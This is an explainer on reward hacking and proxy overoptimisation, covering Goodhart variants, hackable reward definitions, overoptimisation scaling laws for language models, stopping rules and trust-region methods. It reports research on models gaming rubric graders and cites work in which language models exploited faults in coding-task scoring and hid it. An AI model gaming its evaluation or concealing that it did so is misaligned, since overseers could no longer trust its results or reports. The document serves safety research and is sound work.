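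*Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor at the start, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. When this condition holds, the process ends with lower utility than it began with. Suppose a university department judges itself by the number of papers it publishes, and the significance of each paper is an omitted attribute. The department might gain by publishing more papers of slightly less significance. Actual Balance holds if publishing any number of papers of minimal significance would leave the department worse off than it is now.

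Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility of that same proxy-maximising state.

| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Balance | Holds | Holds |
| Actual Balance | Holds | Fails |
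| Ideal proxy loss | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Actual proxy loss | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The ideal proxy loss helps a designer decide whether to measure and pursue true utility instead of the proxy. Doing so may take a lot of resources, and it is worthwhile if those resources are worth less than the ideal proxy loss. A designer who cannot pursue true utility at all has to choose between the proxy and leaving things alone, so only the actual proxy loss matters. Both definitions assume that a single state is best for the proxy. If several tie, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true utility.

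Checking Actual Balance requires only a ranking by true utility, not the scale needed to calculate a loss. The department must be confident that it is better today than it would be with a flood of trivial papers, but it does not have to decide how much better.

### Optimisers that partly share the goal

In this model the process pursues only the proxy, but a trained AI system may still give some weight to qualities that its evaluation omits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom to this case. An agent divides limited effort among several kinds of quality. If the designers give quality i a weight of wᵢ and the evaluation gives it a weight of rᵢ (zero for omitted qualities), the agent acts as if the weight were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the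 evaluation drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers only one of them, with the correct weight, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The designers would want effort split evenly. With λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality, and the total of the two qualities is 5% lower than under an even split. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99%, and the total is 23% lower. The omitted quality falls in both cases but stays above its minimum, so partial alignment can make the outcome less extreme than the one in Theorem 1.

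Wang and Huang propose a *distortion index*, the agent's weight for a quality divided by the designers' weight, as a check before deployment. Developers can often calculate how a reward model's score responds to each quality, but they would still have to estimate λ and their own weights. The preprint treats an index below 1 as a sign that a measured quality will get too little effort. This can be wrong, because effort depends on how the index for one quality compares with the others. If the evaluation gave the measured quality a weight of 0.8 in the example with λ = 0.5, its index would be 0.9, yet it would get 76% of the effort.

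### Proxies that leave nothing out

A proxy can also go wrong while depending on every attribute. Neth's example is a designer who does not know how to weight two attributes and so counts them equally. If true utility in the happiness and beauty example is 3x + y and the proxy is x + y, the process ends with a true utility of 13.3 out of a possible 14.0. Theorem 1 does not apply to such proxies, and the harm can be mild.

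A proxy that matches the true goal in most cases can still lead to the worst possible outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An AI agent agrees with them about the first three settings but values the crash at 1. If it optimises hard enough, it will almost certainly choose the crash.

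Cross and colleagues measure a proxy's error by the share of states where it differs from the true value. If there are finitely many states, and people value at least some of them differently but none as perfect, then any error tolerance that allows a mistake about even one state also allows a *catastrophic* proxy, meaning that optimising it drives expected true value to its minimum. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, so an agent could be right about 99.9999% of them and still choose the worst. They also find a condition under which some proxies that are sensitive to every attribute are catastrophic.

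These proofs show that such a proxy could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. They also show why average accuracy is poor evidence of safety under strong optimisation. A strong optimiser goes to the states that the proxy ranks highest, so safety depends on whether the proxy is right about those states.

### How rarely a proxy is safe for every policy

The conditions so far compare the start with the end. A stricter condition is that no increase in the proxy along the way can lower true utility. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the score on one reward while lowering it on the other, and *unhackable* otherwise.

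"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return on one while lowering it on the other. It proves that when all policies are possible, including random ones, an unhackable pair must either rank every policy in the same order or include a reward that gives every policy the same score. Expected return is the dot product of a reward and a policy's action frequencies, so policies with the same return lie in a flat slice through the space of those frequencies. If two rewards have different slices through the same point, a small move in some direction raises one return and lowers the other. Unless one of the rewards scores every policy the same, the pair is therefore unhackable only when the projected angle between them is zero.

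The chatbot with three possible responses has true rewards of 0, 1 and 5 for them. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 to the third response and 0 to the others never ranks a worse response above a better one, but it can still give a worse policy a higher score. A policy that always gives the second response scores 0 on the proxy and has a true score of 1. A policy that gives the first response 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time scores 0.1 on the proxy, but its true score is only 0.5.

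The proof assumes finite numbers of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and what happens next. The result applies to any set that contains some policy and all sufficiently small variations on it, so it holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

If there are finitely many possible policies, and they don't all behave the same way, then any true reward has a non-constant, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and cleaning each is worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, but one that rewards only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. In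 this setting, a proxy can safely omit rooms if their combined value is no greater than that of any single room it includes.

A hackable proxy may cause no harm, because the two policies that reveal the conflict may never both arise in training. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser one from Laidlaw and colleagues. By this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy is hackable only if the proxy's best policy has a lower true return than the starting policy. The chatbot's proxy is not hackable by this definition, since its best policy is always to give the third response. The looser definition is close to a test of whether actual proxy loss is positive. It suits a designer who cares only about the final result, while one who may have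 to stop training at any point is better served by the strict definition.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Competition for resources is only one way a proxy can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms and note that they often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise them. Suppose each score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same spread. An item that scores 10 then has an expected true value of 5, and one that scores 20 has an expected true value of 10. High scores overstate the true value, but a higher score still predicts a higher true value, so this kind of noise does not turn the proxy against the true goal. Heavy-tailed errors can be worse, because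 the highest scores may then reflect little except error.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves the system into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The designers may have fitted a simple formula that was accurate only for ordinary cases, or the system may behave differently at extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change in behaviour is sharp.

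*Causal* Goodhart occurs when intervening changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. An energy company might use wind measurements to choose a site, then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

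*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly a legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned that its findings might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, though it did not expect its own models to be capable of this. Neth cites work from 2025 in which language models exploited faults in the scoring of coding tasks and hid that they had done so.

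The resource model mainly captures the extremal variant. The proxy can be a good guide near the start, but the process then moves to a region where the included attributes are plentiful and the omitted ones scarce. The model also has a causal element, because the process itself takes resources away from the omitted attributes. It doesn't include measurement noise or an agent that tampers with the score, so designers have to consider those dangers separately.

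### Checks before optimisation starts

A designer can start by listing everything whose decline would matter, then crossing off whatever the proxy already measures. It helps to ask what an unscrupulous person would sacrifice to raise the proxy quickly. With AI agents, the list can grow faster than the number of tools. Wang and Huang assume that some pairs of tools can interact badly even if each tool works well alone, and going from 10 tools to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

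The outcome also depends on how low each omitted attribute could fall. In the recommendation example, with floors of zero, true utility ended at 14.1. If the designers could guarantee that diversity and well-being never fell below 4, the same proxy would lead to a final true utility of 19.7, which is higher than at the start. The floor must hold while the proxy is being optimised, so someone has to be able to tell when an attribute is close to it. That may be much easier than measuring the attribute precisely enough to include it in the proxy. A stricter version holds every omitted attribute at its starting value.

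Whether optimising the proxy does harm then depends on how good the starting state is. Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. Suppose the recommendation system starts with diversity and well-being at 5 instead of 6, so that true utility is 16. With well-being at zero and the other three attributes balanced, utility could be 17.3, so Actual Balance fails for well-being, and for diversity by the same calculation. Optimising the proxy still lowers true utility to 14.1. A more accurate test compares the start with the best state in which all the omitted attributes are at their floors at once, because Theorem 1 implies that a process that settles will end in such a state. If the start is better than that state, the proxy will eventually do harm, but if the start is very poor, even a crude proxy can be worth optimising.

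These comparisons concern the long run and don't show how fast true utility falls as the proxy rises. From (3, 3), a process that raises x alone for as long as it can keeps true utility at or above its starting level until x reaches 4, when it has made 80% of the possible gain in the proxy. The model also allows a process to move almost directly to (3.01, 0), which halves true utility for a proxy gain of 0.01. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a process can waste resources in this way, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case result.

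A process that ends in a better state can still lose much of its utility along the way. For example, a process that starts at (2, 2) could pass through (2.01, 0), with half its original utility, before ending slightly better off at (4.25, 0). If a limit on lost utility applies at every step, a designer needs to know the intermediate states as well as the final one, and has to measure true utility, or something close to it, while the process runs.

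## Deciding when to stop optimising

People can still use a proxy that helps at first and does harm later, provided they stop in time. But the proxy's score keeps rising after the turning point, so they need another way to decide when to stop, such as a bound on how wrong the proxy is, or a better evaluation that is impractical to use at every step.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point with geometry. Their term for the action frequencies behind the projected angle is the policy's *occupancy measure*:

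η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ·P(the policy is in situation s and takes action a at time t).

The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a *convex polytope*, a shape with flat sides and no dents, like a triangle or a cube but usually with many more dimensions. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation. Expected return is the dot product of the reward and the occupancy measure, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the polytope, and moving further in that direction raises the return.

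The chatbot with three possible responses makes a single decision, so its occupancy measure is the three response probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle with one corner for each response. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 5. Suppose a proxy scores the same responses 0, 5 and 4. The projected angle between this proxy and the true reward is 60°. Training starts from equal probabilities and follows the path of *steepest ascent*, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

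| | Start | Where the path turns | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the responses | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0.56, 0.44 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Proxy | 3 | 4.56 | 5 |
| True reward | 2 | 2.78 | 1 |
| True reward if the responses were worth 1, 5 and 0 | 2 | 2.78 | 5 |

At first the path runs parallel to the proxy's direction, which is less than 90° from the true reward's, so true reward rises too. Any proxy within 90° of the true reward gives this initial rise, as long as the path starts in the interior of the polytope. When the probability of the first response reaches zero, the path turns and follows the edge of the triangle, moving probability from the third response to the second. Each unit of probability moved still raises the proxy by 1 but lowers true reward by 4.

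A turn is not always harmful. In the last row, the true rewards are also at 60° to the proxy, but true reward keeps rising to the end. An observer cannot tell from the proxy's scores or the angle which of the two cases applies.

In larger problems the path meets one boundary after another and may turn each time. The proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. If a later segment gained faster than the one before it, a straight line cutting the corner between them would also have gained faster than the earlier segment. Steepest ascent would have followed that line, which lies inside the polytope because the polytope is convex. As the gain per unit of distance falls, the path turns further from the proxy's direction, and a fall in true reward becomes more likely.

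Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such falls happen in small simulated environments, including grids, grids with a cliff edge, trees and environments with random transitions. In each they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy under increasing pressure. True reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Proxies at larger angles tended to produce larger falls and earlier peaks, while the number of situations made no significant difference. People do not design rewards at random, so this percentage is weak evidence of how often such falls happen in real projects.

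### A stopping rule for the worst case

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping before any fall. Let v be the change in the occupancy measure over one step, R₁ the proxy, and M the projection used to calculate the projected angle. If v makes an angle φ with MR₁, the proxy increases by ‖MR₁‖·cos φ per unit of distance.

True reward falls exactly when v points more than 90° away from the true reward's direction. Suppose the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. In the worst case it leans away from v, and the angle between them is φ + θ. A fall is therefore possible only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. So the rule is to stop before the first step for which

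(proxy gain) / ‖v‖ < sin(θ)·‖MR₁‖.

Everything in this formula except θ comes from the proxy and the policies, so nobody has to measure true reward during the run.

For instance, suppose ‖MR₁‖ = 1 and θ = 30°, so the threshold is 0.5. If three successive segments have slopes of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, the process should stop before the third. That segment makes an angle of about 66° with the proxy, so its angle with the true reward could be up to 96°.

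The rule is very cautious. If the true reward also has length 1, the third segment could lower it by at most 0.11 per unit of distance or raise it by as much as 0.80, so the rule gives up a possible gain to rule out a much smaller loss. In the chatbot example with θ = 60°, the rule stops optimisation where the path turns. If the responses are worth 0, 1 and 5, stopping there avoids a fall from 2.78 to 1, but if they are worth 1, 5 and 0, it forgoes a rise from 2.78 to 5.

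Because the slopes never increase along the path, a segment below the threshold can't be followed by one above it. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the stopping point therefore has the highest worst-case true reward of any point on the path. If an optimiser's slopes sometimes increase, the rule still prevents any fall in true reward but may stop too soon.

In the chatbot example, the guarantee fails if θ is set too low. After the turn, the slope is 0.19 times that of the first segment. Someone who set θ to 10° would use a threshold of 0.17, so they would continue optimising and true reward would drop to 1.

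In the experiments, where the researchers knew the true reward and could calculate the angle, the rule prevented every fall, but stopping early also lost true reward. The average loss ranged from 10% in environments with random transitions, where half of the runs lost almost nothing, to 44% in the cliff grids, where a quarter of the runs lost more than 71%. Losses on this scale are not surprising, since about four fifths of all the data points showed no fall to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

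They also describe a method that searches the whole polytope, rather than a single path, for the policy with the best worst case. The method maximises the part of the occupancy measure that lies along the proxy's direction, minus tan θ times the part at right angles to it. With θ = 30°, each unit of sideways movement must come with at least 0.58 units of movement along the proxy's direction to avoid lowering the objective. Every local maximum of this objective is also a global one, so step-by-step improvement can't get stuck at a lower peak.

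Both methods require occupancy measures and the projection M, which are hard to calculate in large problems. Karwowski and colleagues had to approximate the path even in their small environments. Language model researchers usually track the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is simpler, and look for the point where quality peaks.

### Overoptimisation curves for language models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published the best-known curves of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

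They compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed these formulas, where α and β are positive constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method:

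| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance where the gain is back to zero | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

The peaks are where the slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β log d − β for reinforcement learning. Setting each slope to zero and solving for d gives the second row.

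With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and the gain is 1. At a KL divergence of 16, the whole gain is lost. Reaching 4 takes about 150 samples per prompt and reaching 16 takes about 24 million, so doing that much damage would require a great deal of sampling. The curve is also flat near its peak. Stopping at a KL divergence of 2.25 gives up only 6% of the best possible gain, so when the position of the peak is uncertain, stopping a little early loses little.

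The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the start of optimisation, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula more strictly. They chose it using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

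Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably raise the gold score at that divergence. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the start. In these experiments, a penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not make the proxy safer to optimise. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

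A KL divergence that is safe for one method may also be unsafe for another. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes a similar problem across model sizes. Its training rewarded varied output and had no penalty for leaving the starting policy. A 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

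People sometimes prefer a response that only appears to do what they want. An experiment that treats the gold model's labels as the truth cannot detect this error, so the real peak could come earlier than the measured one.

### Later tests of the curves

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The best-known such method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs even with no reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries.

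As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula fitted this pattern well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't show which formula is right, and the two predict very different declines far from the start.

Under weak KL penalties, most runs performed best surprisingly early, after only a quarter of a single pass through the data. The usual training statistics were little help in finding this point. For DPO, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was strongly related to the win rate.

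Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the data covering so little of the space of possible responses. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contains two judgements, one preferring the first to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. DPO's training loss is then lowest whenever the model gives those two responses equal probability. The loss can therefore be just as low for a model that almost always gives the third response, which nobody has judged, as for one that splits its answers evenly between the first two.

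The amount of preference data should therefore affect how far it is safe to optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a formula for this. In their model, the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and the starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain of any policy is at most

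σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

This is close to the formula for the best of many random draws. The highest of m independent normal values is, on average, about σ√(2 log m) above the mean when m is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so the best choice the data can support is the best of those. By a separate argument, the gain is at most σ√(2K), however much data there is.

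The two limits meet when K is about log(2pM), so Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. If p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the limits meet at 7.6 nats, and the gain is at most 3.9σ. Ten times as much data would add only 2.3 nats to the budget and raise the maximum gain by 14%.

With the ideal proxy used in the proof, the formula levels off beyond that point but never falls, so a larger KL budget neither helps nor harms. The theorem therefore shows where optimisation stops improving quality, but the evidence that quality then declines still comes from experiments.

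To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. A formula based on √(log M) accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. One based on log M fitted almost as well overall, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Formulas based on M or √M fitted much worse. The experiments therefore strongly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but they don't clearly distinguish √(log M) from log M.

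The gold scores were not normally distributed, which is some evidence that the pattern holds without the assumption of normality. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and the preferences came from a reward model rather than from people. They also used the gold scores to find each peak, which a developer with only a proxy could not do.

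Developers can also add data over repeated rounds, retraining the reward model on new judgements each time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that this reduces overoptimisation and that the improvements start to level off after three rounds.

### Finding the peak during a run

The constants in these curves vary with the model, the data and the method, so a developer usually has to find the peak during training. In the latest published measurements, the judges are frontier models, but the models being trained are much smaller.

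Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and a grading model decided which items each answer met. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the grading but was not used in training.

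With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores soon levelled off. Among the medical rubric items that the weak grader had newly credited, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end of the run. The weak grader's own scores were highest at or near the last checkpoint, so relying on them would not have led anyone to stop earlier.

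One remedy is to score some outputs regularly with a second, stronger judge. This judge will have faults too, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias only shifts its score curve up or down, and cannot make that curve fall while the training judge's curve rises. A bias that depends on the output is a bigger problem, because if the second judge gives long answers lower scores and training makes answers longer, its scores can fall even though quality has not.

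Scores also vary by chance, so a single drop is weak evidence that quality has fallen. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a simple rule of stopping after k declines in a row on a separate evaluation and keeping the best saved version. If quality is flat and the scores contain only independent noise, any four consecutive scores have a 1 in 24 chance of showing three declines. A larger k causes fewer false alarms but wastes more computation after the peak. If the earlier version is saved, stopping late does little other harm. When people can't undo the steps, as with a change to a public service, they have no saved version to return to and need to stop before they are certain that quality has peaked.

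Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, collected its answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This *self-internalization gap* shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weak graders, it stopped shrinking partway through training, while the training reward continued to rise.

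Choosing an accurate judge at the start may not remove the need to decide carefully when to stop. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, then used the judges to train other models to write them. A larger gold judge gave the writers Elo ratings, as in chess. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but judges that answered directly produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

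In one run, a writer trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A writer trained with the same judge model before it had learned to judge stories was rated 542 at that step. Training the judge made it more accurate, and using the trained judge produced a better writer if the run stopped at the peak, but a worse one if it continued to step 460.

Reasoning may not be the cause of the difference, because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods. The gold judge answered directly, which may have favoured judges that also did so, and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. The fall from 803 to 501 is harder to dismiss, because both figures come from the same gold judge at two stages of one run.

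A stopping signal can't detect a loss in qualities that its standard doesn't measure. Even with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. By the standard of the judges without the rubric, that run should have stopped much earlier, or perhaps never started.

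## Limiting each step or limiting total distance from the start

People who can't tell when a proxy will peak can limit either the size of each step or the total distance from the starting point. Small steps make each update more reliable, but they don't prevent drift. Limiting total distance does prevent it, but the limit is measured from the starting point, which may itself be far from the reference.

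### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a process adds an error of 0.01. If every error points in the same direction, the total after 10,000 steps is 100. If the errors are independent and equally likely to point either way, most of them cancel, and the typical total is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A biased evaluation adds error in the same direction at every step, so the total of 100 applies to most of the failures described so far.

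Now suppose each step also moves the process 5% of the way back to its starting point. If the distance from the start is d, then after the next step it is at most 0.95d + 0.01. The distance stops growing when 5% of it equals the 0.01 added by each step, which happens at 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

| Steps | Errors in the same direction | Independent errors (typical total) | Errors in the same direction, with a 5% pull back |
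|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.2 |

Independent errors still add up without limit, but more slowly. The pull back toward the starting point works even when the direction of the errors is unknown, because it needs only a record of that point.

Limiting total distance from the start also restricts movement towards the reference as much as movement away from it. If the reference lies 3 units from the start and each step of 0.01 leads straight towards it, a process limited to 0.2 units from the start can never reduce its deviation from the reference below 2.8.

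### Guaranteed improvement at every step

Reinforcement learning methods that limit step size do so because their estimates can be wrong. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the current policy throughout. If the advantages are exact, a policy that always takes the action with the highest advantage is at least as good as the current one. If the estimates used to calculate them can be wrong by up to ε, the return may fall by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 198ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

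Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether any measure of performance could be sure to improve at every step. Their method, *conservative policy iteration*, moves only part of the way to the candidate policy π′:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′.

Let A be the average advantage of the candidate's actions in the situations that the current policy visits. For small α, performance rises roughly in proportion to αA. The new policy may also reach situations where the candidate's actions are worse, but the possible loss from this grows with α². If A is positive, a small enough α therefore improves performance.

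If rewards lie between 0 and R, and performance is a weighted average of rewards, then setting α to (1 − γ)A/4R raises performance by at least A²/8R. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and A = 0.1, α is 0.0025, so the new policy follows the candidate one time in 400. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

The method stops when it can no longer find a candidate with a large enough advantage. It must stop eventually, because every update improves performance by at least a fixed amount and performance can't exceed R. Kakade and Langford prove that if the procedure that proposes candidates always comes within ε of the best possible advantage, the method calls it at most 72R²/ε² times, or 7,200 times when R = 1 and ε = 0.1. The guarantees hold with high probability, because the method estimates A from samples.

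Even here, the method improves a different measure from the one the designers care about, which is performance from the situations where the system will really start. It improves performance from a more even spread of starting situations, so that it learns about places the current policy rarely visits. Kakade and Langford say that an update can't in general improve both measures.

The two measures share a best policy, and this limits the final shortfall. With γ = 0.9, if no candidate has an average advantage of 0.0001 or more, the shortfall is at most 0.01 times a mismatch factor. This factor is the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a situation to how often training starts there. If the best policy spends half its time in a situation that training starts from 1% of the time, the factor is at least 50, and the bound is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

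Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any new policy that chooses actions at random. Let V be expected return, and let L be an estimate of the new policy's return that assumes it visits the same situations as the old one. They prove that

V(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C·D,

where D is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. The constant C is 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the size of the largest advantage.

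For the old policy, L equals V and D is zero, so the right-hand side equals the old policy's return. The new policy maximises the right-hand side, so its value there is at least as high as the old policy's return. The new policy's own return is at least as high as that value, so return never falls from one step to the next.

The guarantee allows only tiny steps. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.0001 already subtracts almost 4 from the guaranteed return. In practice, Schulman and colleagues maximise L subject to a fixed limit on divergence, which defines a *trust region* around the current policy. They also use the average divergence instead of the largest and estimate the advantages from samples. After these changes, they claim only that the method "tends to give monotonic improvement". *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a weaker guarantee, which limits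 how much a single step can lower the return by an amount that depends on the size of the trust region.

Large neural networks all work by approximation, and errors in the estimates can corrupt the updates. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still had no version that kept its step-by-step guarantee when a program approximates the values instead of storing one for each situation.

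Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to V, the return under the training reward. If that reward is a proxy, the theorem guarantees only that the proxy return will not fall, a condition the two-coordinate process met at every step as it moved to the right.

### What a limit on each step allows

The other gap concerns distance. *MMLA* measured the distance between policies by *total variation*, which ranges from 0 to 1. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard conversion, Pinsker's inequality, which states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A KL limit of 0.0002 on each update therefore allows a total variation of up to 0.01 per update. After 100 updates, the bound on total distance reaches 1, the maximum possible, and no longer limits how far the policy can move.

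The policy may have moved much less if the updates shift it in different directions. Suppose a policy outputs a number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and each update shifts the mean by 0.02. The KL divergence between the policies before and after one update is 0.02²/2 = 0.0002.

| | KL divergence from start | Total variation from start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 update | 0.0002 | 0.008 |
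| 100 updates in random directions (typical) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 100 updates in the same direction | 2 | 0.68 |
| 300 updates in the same direction | 18 | 0.997 |

Adding up the divergences of 100 updates gives 0.02, which is about right for the total divergence from the start if the updates go in random directions. If they all go in the same direction, the true total is 100 times higher. Measuring the distance from the start directly is therefore a more reliable way to track drift than adding up the steps.

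The most common training method doesn't reliably limit each step either. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the model produced, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) divides the new probability by the old one. When this ratio moves outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, PPO removes the incentive to push it further. Qi and colleagues point out that the ratio is a poor guide to how much the policy has changed. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, though only about 1% of the probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is within the range, though 19% has moved. They replace the ratio with an estimate of the divergence between the old and new policies, and report more stable training and better results on a mathematics competition.

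*ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of PPO. Once a ratio has left PPO's range, nothing pulls it back, and momentum from earlier updates can carry it further. In the paper's tests on Atari games with a range of 0.9 to 1.1, 7.88% of samples were outside the range on average. The paper's own method, also called ANO, pushes such samples back towards the boundary and reduced this to 1.21%.

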